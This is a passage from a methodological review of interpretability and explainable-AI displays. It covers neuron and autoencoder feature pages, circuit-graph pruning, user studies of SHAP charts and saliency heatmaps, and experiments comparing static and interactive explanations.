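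Cammarata warns that the estimate also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to be predictions that the word "boat" was about to appear. The software had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models and the criteria have changed since then, so the rise to 90% may not be due to better ways of looking alone.

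Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, have investigators look at what a neuron adds to the output instead of the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a clear example of a mixed neuron if judged by these inputs. But in both cases it pushes the model toward "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. It does this with negative activations, so a page of its highest positive activations would omit both examples. The automatic description of when the neuron activates also doesn't mention John.

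Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still contribute different concepts in different texts, so the result is compatible with what Bolukbasi and colleagues saw in BERT.

These findings complicate any comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoders. Autoencoder features are typically zero or positive, so a single list of top examples suits them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Showing both kinds of unit on the same one-list page would be unfair to neurons because it would hide one of the two important extremes of each, so the effect of the presentation depends on the method being tested.

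### Building a circuit graph

A circuit graph shows how components combine to produce one particular output. The nodes may be autoencoder features or neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so using them need not make the graph larger. The software first scores how much each component influences the output and how strongly the components affect each other. It then prunes the weak ones, and a person or a program groups and names the rest. Users often interpret a node by reading its feature page, so a misleading page can lead them to misread the graph.

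A common pruning rule keeps the fewest nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, applied this threshold to 86 graphs. The median graph kept 310 nodes when the target feature was in the part of the model that processes the image, and 493 when it was in the part that processes text. The text graphs were larger because their influence was spread more evenly. Two nodes with 50% and 30% of the influence are enough to reach the threshold, but it takes eight nodes with 10% each. A larger graph may therefore mean only that no node dominates. *DifFRACT* describes the result as "a small interpretable size", but node counts cannot show whether readers can interpret the graphs.

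The order of the steps can change what a graph appears to show. Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a researcher wants to know whether it works out "Texas" along the way. In this invented example, three separate features stand for Texas.

| Component | Influence | Prune first | Group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30% | Kept | Kept |
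| Dallas | 22% | Kept | Kept |
| Say "Austin" | 18% | Kept | Kept |
| Say a city | 11% | Kept | Dropped |
| Texas (three features) | 7%, 6%, 6% | Dropped | Kept as one node with 19% |

If the software prunes first, the four largest nodes reach 81% and all three Texas features disappear. The reader sees Dallas leading straight to Austin and may conclude that the model memorized the pair. If the software groups first, Texas becomes the third-largest node and stays in the graph, and the reader sees a model that identifies the state and then its capital. In practice, some grouping happens before pruning and some after. *DifFRACT* merges copies of the same feature at different positions before it prunes, while the interface in *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users build clusters from the features in the graph.

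Users who plan to intervene on a circuit may also need to see components that the graph leaves out. Many sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. If a user switches off one feature, another that was just below the cutoff may become active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that graphs predict the effects of interventions far better when the software recalculates which features are above the cutoff. To know what an intervention will turn on, users therefore need the predicted change for every downstream feature, including inactive ones.

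*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to isolate the value of grouping and naming features. It takes a real graph of 1,182 features for the Dallas question and compares a person's selection and grouping with an automatic one. One control, an unlabelled list of the most influential features, tests whether influence scores alone are enough. The other uses shuffled labels as a placebo. The same four versions would suit a study of human readers, though one graph is too few for general conclusions about curation.

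### Tests with people

*FaCT* (2025) tested displays of concepts inside image-recognition networks. Thirty-eight volunteers saw the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. Concepts from a sparse autoencoder scored much higher than the network's own channels. Both were shown in the same format, which may have suited one kind better.

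The study also compared the same autoencoder concepts with and without highlighting of the image regions that mattered. Highlighting raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the analysis covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Low averages from a small group of raters are partly due to chance, so a second group would probably have given higher ratings even to the plain images. Using a third group to pick the difficult concepts would have avoided this problem. The highlighted version also gives raters more information, since it shows them where to look. And the scale measures whether people felt they could find a meaning, which they can feel even when the meaning they find is wrong.

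Asking people to name the concept is more demanding and slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what two image features responded to, using five top images with scores drawn on them. The researchers stopped at two features because the tasks already took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 21 hours to cover 100 features in a single display.

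Studies of complete tools have been even smaller. The five PhD students who tried SAEfarer explored the news model for 30 minutes and rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average. The study can identify problems with the interface, but because nobody worked without the tool, it cannot show that feature pages reveal more about a model's errors than reading the articles it misclassified.

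In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that explains image classifications. It ranks autoencoder features by their contribution to a prediction and shows example images and a text description for each. Users can then weaken or strengthen a feature with a slider, a technique called steering, and rerun the model. One task involved images that the model misclassified because of words written on them. In the other, changing a man to a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first worked with the ranked features alone, then got the slider.

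All eight participants corrected both errors, and six said after steering that they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond. Labarta and colleagues caution that steering always came second, so practice and growing familiarity with the task could also explain the change in trust. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the tool helped people find the faults, because no group worked without it and, as one participant pointed out, the causes were visible in the images themselves. Because everyone succeeded, the experiment also could not have detected an advantage for another method or display. One participant fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or the feature responsible, so a successful repair is not good evidence of understanding.

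The interviews are more informative about the display. Seven of the eight participants valued the example images, but four found the text descriptions of the same features confusing. A text-only version might have made those features seem much less interpretable. Only one participant understood what the slider did to the activation. Most of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights.

The ranking may also have shaped how people worked. Seven participants tried to fix errors by suppressing features, and only two tried strengthening the ones that supported the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suspect this happened because their interface put the features most responsible for the wrong prediction at the top. Ranking the features by their support for the correct answer would test this without changing the method.

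## Drawing the same values in different ways

After choosing which values to show, a designer has to decide how to draw them. In the loan example, a contribution of +0.17 could be drawn as a long bar, a segment in a row of segments, or a dark shade of red. Each can represent the number exactly, but people read some better than others.

### How accurately people read charts

Research on chart reading is much older than explainable AI. *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) listed ten basic judgements people make when reading numbers off a chart and ranked them by expected accuracy. Position along a common scale came first, followed by position on separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle tied for third, ahead of area, then volume and curvature. Shading and colour saturation came last. *An experiment in graphical perception* later tested six of these judgements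 and separated some of the ties. Position was the most accurate, as expected, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Accuracy also depended on the distance between the two objects being compared.

In the standard task, people look at two marked elements and estimate what percentage the smaller is of the larger, as Heer explains in *Visualization Evaluation of the Masses, by the Masses, and for the Masses*. With bars for +0.07 and +0.17, the right answer is 41%. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated earlier experiments of this kind with paid online workers. A project report on Grantome, a website that collects grant records, describes the results of such replications as valid, which is reassuring because several of the experiments below also recruited people online.

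A rule from psychophysics shows roughly how far readers can misjudge values. Perceived magnitude is roughly proportional to actual magnitude raised to a power, and only a power of 1 preserves ratios. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give powers of 0.87 for area on maps and 0.33 for brightness. The contribution of +0.17 is 2.4 times as large as +0.07, but it would look about 2.2 times as big if a designer drew the two as circles with proportional areas, and only 1.3 times as bright if the designer used patches of light with proportional intensity.

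For SHAP values, a bar chart in which all bars start from zero ranks highest, because readers can compare the ends of the bars along one scale. In a waterfall plot the bars start at different points, so readers must compare lengths, but they can read the running total by position. A force plot also relies on length, and a heatmap relies on colour, which is at the bottom of the ranking.

These differences may not affect every task. A reader who only has to say whether +0.17 or +0.07 is larger will probably be right with any of these displays, whereas +0.07 and +0.05 are easier to confuse. Cleveland and McGill value charts for revealing patterns. They warn against treating accuracy as a chart's main purpose, since a table of numbers would serve that purpose better, but they assume that more accurate basic judgements make patterns easier to see.

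### Three charts of the same SHAP values

Collaris and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for explanations. They trained a model to predict Boston house prices from 12 features and drew its SHAP values for two houses as bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots. The force plot is meant to make the positive and negative contributions look as if they are pushing against each other.

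The first experiment used data from 267 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three charts, one for each house. There were 12 versions, covering the three possible pairs of charts, with the charts and the houses each in either order. This *counterbalancing* prevented any chart from always being shown with the easier house or always coming second, when readers had more practice.

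Participants answered the same nine questions about each house, in random order. Two covered basic importance, four covered positive and negative effects, and three covered additivity (how contributions combine). The percentages below are calculated from the study's regression for a participant of typical ability, averaged over the two orders.

| Questions | Example | Bar | Waterfall | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
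| Basic (2) | Which feature contributes most to the price? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Positive and negative (4) | Which feature is the second most important negative contributor? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity (3) | What is the combined effect of two features? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

In the regression, the force plot lowered the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a correct answer on the basic questions by 0.74 compared with the bar chart. The odds fell from about 7 to 1 with the bar chart to 3.3 to 1 with the force plot, or from 87% to 77% correct. People also took longer to answer these questions with force plots.

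Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well, which is surprising for the additivity questions because a waterfall plot does part of the addition for the reader. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the more complicated chart may cancel out this benefit. However, the estimates lean toward the waterfall plot on these questions, and it did slightly better than the bar chart in the second scenario. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a small one.

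Some mistakes had little to do with how the values were drawn. One question was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because SHAP values do not show the effect of a change. However, 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. They may have relied on common sense, such as by assuming that more crime must lower house prices. None of the three charts corrected this misunderstanding, and a designer would probably need to add a warning or a way to test changes.

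Collaris and colleagues report that the force plot's disadvantage disappeared in the second scenario. Everyone who saw a force plot second had already answered questions with one of the other charts, which may have taught them what the contributions meant. If so, the first experiment may overstate the problem for a loan officer who reads such charts every day. The regression supports this explanation for the additivity questions but not for the basic ones, where the estimated change in the gap is −0.57, with a standard error of 0.45. That estimate is in the direction of a larger gap, but it is too uncertain to show that the gap changed.

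It is also unclear what made the force plot difficult. It was laid out horizontally, while the other two plots were vertical. This layout, the idea of pushing forces, or unfamiliarity could have lowered the scores.

The second experiment, with 279 new participants, tried to improve two of the charts. The waterfall plot now read from top to bottom, and the force plot put positive contributions on the right, as the other charts did. Neither change notably improved performance. The force plot's disadvantage on basic questions looked smaller, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.1). Sensible redesigns can evidently fail to improve performance, though this experiment tried only one new version of each chart.

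Participants did somewhat worse on basic questions in the second experiment, where the log-odds of a correct answer with the bar chart were 0.46 lower. The redesign cannot explain this drop, because the bar chart had not changed. Starting from 87% correct, a drop of this size would mean about 81%. Two groups of participants recruited at different times can therefore differ by more than half as much as the bar chart and the force plot did. Someone who compared one team's bar chart with another team's force plot could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the display.

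The SHAP values were the same in every chart, so the experiments show that the drawing alone can change how well people answer. The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison and the task. Over all nine questions in the first experiment, the force plot lowered scores by about 6 percentage points, or roughly half a question. It lowered them by about 10 points on the basic questions and did not lower them on the positive and negative ones.

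These results offer a rough check on the earlier worked example, which assumed that scores vary between displays by 0.3 of the standard deviation between users. In the first experiment, people's underlying ability varied by about 0.93 in log-odds. The three charts varied by about 0.5 of that amount on basic questions, 0.4 on additivity, and less than 0.1 on positive and negative effects. Three charts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the comparison leaves out luck in individual answers. Including it would make the figures smaller. Still, 0.3 looks reasonable for some tasks and much too high for others.

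The researchers expected skilled readers to gain more from the complicated charts, but found little sign of this even when they combined both experiments (546 people). Self-rated visual skill and knowledge of AI did not noticeably change which chart worked best. *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025) reports that standard SHAP charts can confuse even people with a background in mathematics or statistics. Designers should probably not assume that a difficult chart will be fine for experts.

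### Highlighted words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, examined how people read heatmaps on text. Fifty online workers each saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. They rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative.

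The researchers assigned the scores at random, with different scores for each participant, so long words, for example, were no darker than short ones on average. There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, but if people consistently rate long words higher than short words of the same shade, something other than the score must be affecting their ratings.

The shade had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise probably happened because the same shade covers a larger area on a longer word. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings, and emotionally charged words received higher ones. Ratings also drifted upward during the session.

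Some of these distortions come from the drawing and others from the reader's beliefs. One participant rated a full stop marked in red at only 3, explaining that they didn't see why punctuation would be important. A different display might remove the effect of coloured area, but it is less likely to change people's minds about punctuation.

In a second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, the effects of word length and sentence length appeared again, as did the drift over time. Capital letters also raised ratings. In a third study, with 60 people, the researchers replaced the random scores with real ones from integrated gradients, a common feature-attribution method, and word length still had an effect.

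That third study also compared three displays of the same scores. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlighting, 50 with corrected colours, and 50 with a bar for each word. The correction made a word lighter if the researchers' statistical model predicted that people would overrate it, and darker if it predicted that they would underrate it.

| Display | Effect of word length | Drift during the session |
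|---|---|---|
| Ordinary highlighting | Present | Ratings too low at first |
| Corrected colours | Present, in a different form | Nearly removed |
| Bars | Nearly removed | Ratings too high at first |

Bars solved the problem of word length by giving every word the same amount of space for its score, but most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from judging each word relative to the rest of the sentence, since a bar has a fixed top and bottom, but people still did this. There was also no statistically significant difference in the drift over time between bars and ordinary highlighting.

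Distortions like these could bias a comparison between methods. Suppose one method gives its highest scores to "not" and another gives the same scores to "disappointing". Highlighting would make the second method's explanation look stronger, even though the scores are equal. Bars should remove much of that advantage. The display would then affect the two methods differently, which is a case of moderation.

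Highlighting a word can also change how important the words next to it seem. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, and it depended on which side the highlighted word was on. They question whether designers should keep showing scores word by word.

### Heatmaps on images

An image heatmap may have to show a million scores at once, and a few of them are usually much larger than the rest. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) made a heatmap for a photograph of a fireboat, with each pixel's brightness proportional to its score on a scale from 0 (black) to 255. Viewers could see some of the water jets but not the boat. The heatmap looked almost the same as a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total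 attribution.

A common remedy is *clipping*, which lowers every score above some limit to that limit before assigning the colours. In the fireboat image, the highest score was about 25 times the lowest score needed to cover 75% of the total. Clipping the top 1% of pixels reduced this ratio to about 5. The table shows the effect on four scores.

| Score | Brightness without clipping | Brightness with scores clipped at 5 |
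|---|---|---|
| 25 | 255 | 255 |
| 10 | 102 | 255 |
| 5 | 51 | 255 |
| 1 | 10 | 51 |

A pixel with a score of 1 is practically black in the first version and visible in the second, but scores of 5, 10 and 25 look identical in the second. Both heatmaps can be slightly misleading. A viewer of the first may conclude that the model used only a few spots, while a viewer of the second may conclude that it used large parts of the image about equally.

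Colour and overlay involve similar choices. Sundararajan and colleagues show positive scores in green and negative ones in red. If a designer colours pixels only by the size of their scores, evidence for and against the prediction will look the same. But showing negative scores can add clutter, because they often lie right beside positive ones along the same edge.

Placing the colours on a grey copy of the photograph makes it easy to see where they belong, but hides detail in the original. The researchers suggest letting users switch between the two, or drawing outlines around the important regions. To produce clean outlines, their software first fills small holes and deletes isolated specks, which also removes information that may matter, such as a tiny speck in a medical image.

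Five ophthalmologists compared these options on retinal images that a model had screened for diabetic eye disease. Two of them assessed each image. The underlying scores were the same in every comparison.

| Comparison | Images | Preferred | Main drawback of the preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped or clipped | 87 | Unclipped, about 2 to 1 | Missed important features more often |
| Clipped or outlined | 51 | Outlined, about 2 to 1 | Missed important features more often |

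The doctors complained mainly that clipping highlighted irrelevant features. The software clipped the top 5% of scores and set the lowest 30% to zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that these settings probably revealed too much. A different limit might have reversed the preference, so the result is weak evidence about clipping in general.

The study measured the doctors' preferences but did not test whether any version improved their diagnoses. Doctors may prefer a heatmap that matches their own view of the image, even if it hides what the model used. In one example, the clipped heatmap drew attention to a notch at the edge of the image, which is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspect that cameras that leave such a notch took more of the images with particular diagnoses. A doctor might reasonably call the notch irrelevant, but a developer looking for faults in the model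 would want to see it.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) measured how drawing style affects people's judgement of whether an explanation captures the object in an image. Each of 90 people judged explanations for 60 images in one style, which was heatmaps, contour lines or masks (which reveal every pixel above a threshold). For each image, they saw nine versions with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and selected those that captured the object well. The researchers deliberately chose explanations that fitted the object imperfectly.

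The style made little difference when the fit was poor, but as the fit improved, people accepted more heatmaps and contour drawings than masks. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the area shared by the object and the important region, divided by the area covered by either. For each increase of 0.1 in this measure, people accepted about 0.8 more versions out of nine with heatmaps or contours, but only 0.4 more with masks. The researchers suggest that shading lets people discount weakly highlighted areas, whereas a mask makes every visible pixel look equally important.

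The settings may explain part of the gap, because a mask with a very high threshold shows only a small patch, while the heatmap versions may have differed less from one another. Accepting more versions is also not necessarily better, because the task had no correct answer and did not test whether people understood the model.

The results raise a problem for automatic scoring. Researchers often convert a heatmap into a mask and calculate how well the mask matches the object. If they then show participants the full heatmap, the score applies to an image the participants did not see.

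## Static and interactive explanations

Unlike the static charts and heatmaps described so far, an interactive explanation responds to what the user does. For example, a loan officer might drag a slider to hide the smallest SHAP values (filtering), point at a bar to see the applicant's exact savings (an overlay), change that amount and rerun the model, or type a follow-up question.

Interactive features can raise people's scores by giving them more information or by helping them use the same information better. Filtering mostly helps people use the same information, since it only hides or reveals what the method has already computed. Letting people change an input gives them more information. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a bird-identification display with six menus of two options each, so users could view 64 versions of a bird and see how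 the model's prediction changed. Users of the static display saw one version.

Designers need to know why an interactive tool helps. A printed table of well-chosen examples might do as well as a slider if people benefit only from seeing more predictions, but it won't be enough if they benefit from testing their own guesses. People also tend to spend longer with interactive tools, and the extra time might improve their scores by itself.

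### A mixed record

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest gain. The study asked 199 online workers to learn how a model sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change any of an applicant's 15 attributes and see the resulting decision. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, and a control group saw only a list of attributes. The averages below are calculated from the study's regressions.

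| Version | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, decisions only | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, decisions only | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Making the explanation interactive added about 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of about two, but their coefficients are consistent with a regression that grouped the control condition with the plainest static version, which would make the gain look larger.

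The interactive groups had more information as well as more control. One question was how raising an unnamed attribute from 40 to 70 would affect a particular applicant. Someone who can change one attribute at a time can learn this directly, whereas the applicants in a fixed set usually differ in many ways at once. Comparing results with and without the bar chart partly tests whether this extra information explains the benefit of interaction. The model was linear, so a chart of contributions shows much of what a user could discover by changing inputs. If interaction helped only by adding information, its benefit should shrink when everyone has the chart. It shrank by only about 0.2 answers, but the standard error of that change is about 0.6, so this is weak evidence either way. The interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer on the task.

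Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also gave interactive users extra information in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations...*, but it did not improve their decisions. In two of the three tasks, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release before trial, and in the third they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The static version coloured the important features and showed the model's prediction. The interactive version also showed numerical weights and let people edit the defendant's profile, or delete words from the biography, to see whether the prediction changed.

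This experiment was much larger than most in the field, with 216 people in each of six conditions per task. The two tasks about defendants still provide little evidence about interaction, because accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, including the one with no AI help. The biography task is more informative because having help while making the decisions did raise accuracy, though static and interactive help did not differ significantly. Participants in the tasks about defendants nevertheless rated interactive help as more useful.

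The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people could predict the model's output, while Liu and colleagues tested whether they could predict what actually happened. In one of the tasks about defendants, the model alone was right in 68.4% of cases similar to its training data. Editing a defendant's age shows what the model would predict for someone older, but not whether that prediction would be correct.

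Some people also had little idea what to do with the controls. In a pilot study with 15 participants, some hardly touched them, and others used them for a long time. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues added a video and a reminder before the main experiment.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bove and colleagues (2022) found interaction raised satisfaction but not objective understanding. The 2022 study used an insurance scenario in which the interactive features were limited to a sorted ranking and display of relevant features, so users probably had little to discover.

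### Redirecting an image classifier

*Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested the tool CHM-Corr++ with 18 machine-learning experts. The underlying model identifies a bird by matching patches of its photograph to patches of similar training images. The static version showed five examples of the predicted species with the matching patches marked. In the dynamic version, users could also choose which patches the model should use and rerun it. All participants had to accept or reject the model's original prediction, which was wrong about half the time.

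Across 1,400 decisions, users were right 73.57% of the time with dynamic explanations and 72.68% with static ones (p = 0.749). The published figures match a test that treats each batch of 20 decisions as independent, although 18 people produced all 70 batches. Even with that assumption, which can overstate precision, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of dynamic explanations runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a useful one.

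Users of the dynamic interface reran the model about twice per image, so they saw roughly three predictions per image, compared with one for users of the static interface.

| Original prediction | After the user's changes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never became right | 62.1% |
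| Wrong | Became right | 65.4% |

People seem to have treated a stable prediction as a sign that the model was right and a changing one as a sign that it was wrong. This rule leads them to reject wrong predictions that change, but also right ones that change. The extra information may therefore have affected many decisions without improving them on average. The images could also explain part of the pattern, because predictions may change more easily on photographs that people also find difficult.

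### Three ways to control counterfactuals

Kölmel and colleagues tried to remove the difference in information. Their 64 participants, students of technical subjects, had half an hour to work out how a model used features labelled A to E to predict an outcome, F. The labels had no meaning, so participants could not use common sense to find the answers. The researchers had generated the data so that only A, B and C affected F. Participants could choose one of ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactuals, as often as they liked.

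In the fixed condition, the software always searched for the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction and gave every feature the same weight. In the user-controlled condition, participants could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it. In the system-randomized condition, participants saw the same sliders but couldn't move them, and the software picked new settings at random for each set of counterfactuals.

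| Average | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |

Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, although Kölmel and colleagues had expected the system-randomized group to understand the model best. People who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those in the fixed condition, found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood less.

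The researchers suggest that the fixed group may have overestimated how well they understood a complex system, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. The wording of the question allows a simpler explanation. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", and the application with sliders was more complicated. Someone who understood the model equally well but was unsure about the sliders could reasonably give a lower rating.

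The sliders themselves may also have been confusing. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of which direction made a feature more likely to change. If participants were also unsure about this, some of their frustration came from these particular sliders rather than from having control.

#### What 64 people can show

Each group had about 21 people, and scores for objective understanding had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.4 points, or 0.9 standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the chance is about 35%. Raising that chance to 80% would take 64 people in each group.

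The data can still rule out a large benefit in this task. The user-controlled group scored 0.3 points below the fixed group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The upper end is a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, so interaction is unlikely to raise scores here by as much as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment (roughly 0.8 standard deviations). A benefit might be more likely to appear in a harder task, and Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simpler than many real ones.

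#### Whether the information was equal

The abstract describes the information as equivalent in all three conditions, but the introduction claims only that it was equal in the two conditions with varying settings. The narrower claim is easier to defend because the settings affect which counterfactuals the software finds.

Suppose the prediction changes when A + B + C passes some threshold, and one case falls 10 short. The software measures each change relative to the feature's range. Raising A by 10 uses only 10% of its range of 0 to 100, while the same increase uses 20% of C's range and 50% of B's. A search for the smallest changes will therefore mostly find changes to A, and the user may learn little about B and C.

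A user who can exclude A will see what C does. One who excludes A, B and C will get an error message, because in this example no change to D or E can reverse the prediction. With that message, the user can nearly answer the main question of the task. Users in the fixed condition could not exclude features to get it. In the system-randomized condition, where each feature had a 15% chance of exclusion, A, B and C would all be excluded only about once in 300 sets. The real search was partly random, so people in the fixed condition probably saw some changes to B and C as well, but they could not request them.

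The averages imply that people in the fixed condition also viewed fewer sets of counterfactuals, roughly 30 each, compared with 70 or more per person in each of the other conditions. Both imbalances favoured the groups with varying settings, so they cannot explain why those groups did no better. The extra information may have been useless for the test, or it may have helped about as much as the extra effort hurt.

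A *yoked* design would separate these possibilities. Each person with sliders would have a partner who saw the same counterfactuals, in the same order and for the same length of time, but didn't choose them. Any difference between the partners would be due to control over the counterfactuals.

### Filters, overlays and edited images

Panigrahi and colleagues had 24 participants each use 12 mock-ups that explained a bird classifier. The mock-ups covered three types of explanation (heatmaps, scores for concepts such as "wings", and prototypes), each in four forms. One form was static. The other three each let users do one thing: filter the explanation by importance, point at it for further details, or edit the bird and watch the prediction and explanation change. Participants had about two minutes with each mock-up.

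Participants preferred overlays to both static displays and editing. Overlays added whatever the explanation lacked, such as the name of a body part on a heatmap or the location of a concept in the photograph. Participants also found it easier to connect pixels to body parts with overlays. Twelve people found editing overwhelming, and in 61 of 72 trials participants changed one part at a time and changed it back before trying another. Ratings of how well each form helped people understand the model did not differ significantly.

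Editing did help some people correct a mistake. The static concept chart crossed out concepts that were absent from the photograph, which confused 16 participants. Six of them edited the bird, watched the chart, and worked out what the crossed-out words meant. A short caption might have helped them just as well, so this benefit may reflect a flaw in the static chart more than the value of interaction.

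The study cannot isolate the effect of interaction, and Panigrahi and colleagues say that their interactive versions were not directly comparable to the static ones. For example, the filtered heatmap replaced the shades of colour with a mask. They also collected ratings only once for each form, after participants had seen everything. So although the design crossed explanation type with form, the ratings cannot show, for instance, whether filtering suits heatmaps better than prototypes.

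### The same facts as a story or as answers

Follow-up questions give users another kind of control. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) gave 39 people facts about an AI system's training data and asked them to criticize the system. One group read the facts as a continuous story, while the other could choose questions and read the answers. The format affected what people emphasized, how accurate their criticisms were, and how useful they found the explanation.

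Anik's project summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, describes the system as a hiring tool. Readers of the story version connected several problems and reasoned about the system as a whole. Users of the question-and-answer version made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but tended to investigate only what they already suspected.

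The two versions contained the same facts, at a similar length and reading level. But the interactive version revealed a fact only when someone asked for it, so its users may have read less. A person who never asks about the age of past applicants cannot mention it in a criticism. As in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, people in both conditions had access to the same information but did not necessarily see all of it. Limiting the comparison to facts that each person had opened would help, although people who open many facts may also be more thorough critics.

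### Checking a language model's reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of showing 125 students a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Each student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained a planted error, and identified the faulty step. The baseline was ordinary text. The three interactive versions showed the text one step at a time, turned it into simplified program code that users could step through as in a debugger, or drew it as a graph with arrows connecting the quantities.

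| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Someone who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than any group's average. Finding the faulty step is a more convincing measure because it is much harder to guess. The graph beat ordinary text by 19 percentage points on this measure, and a separate test of that pair gave p < 0.001. The overall tests need correcting, because Zhou and colleagues report the same statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, fault-finding and time, and it can hardly be right for all three. No two formats differed significantly in time.

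The researchers generated all four formats from the same labelled reasoning steps, so the reasoning itself should have been the same. But the interactive versions added a summary of the important quantities, matched their colours throughout, and placed the problem beside the solution. A careful reader could get the same facts from the text, but these additions save work, much as a waterfall plot saves the reader from adding up a table. If a solution uses 12 tiles where the problem gives 10, a summary listing 10 tiles makes the mistake easier to spot.

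None of those additions requires interaction. The complete redesigns helped in the experiment, but a static page with the summary and colours might have produced much of the same gain. Adding such a page as a fifth condition would have tested this. It would also be useful to check whether the faulty step was equally conspicuous in every format, because a language model produced the final displays from material that labelled that step as wrong.

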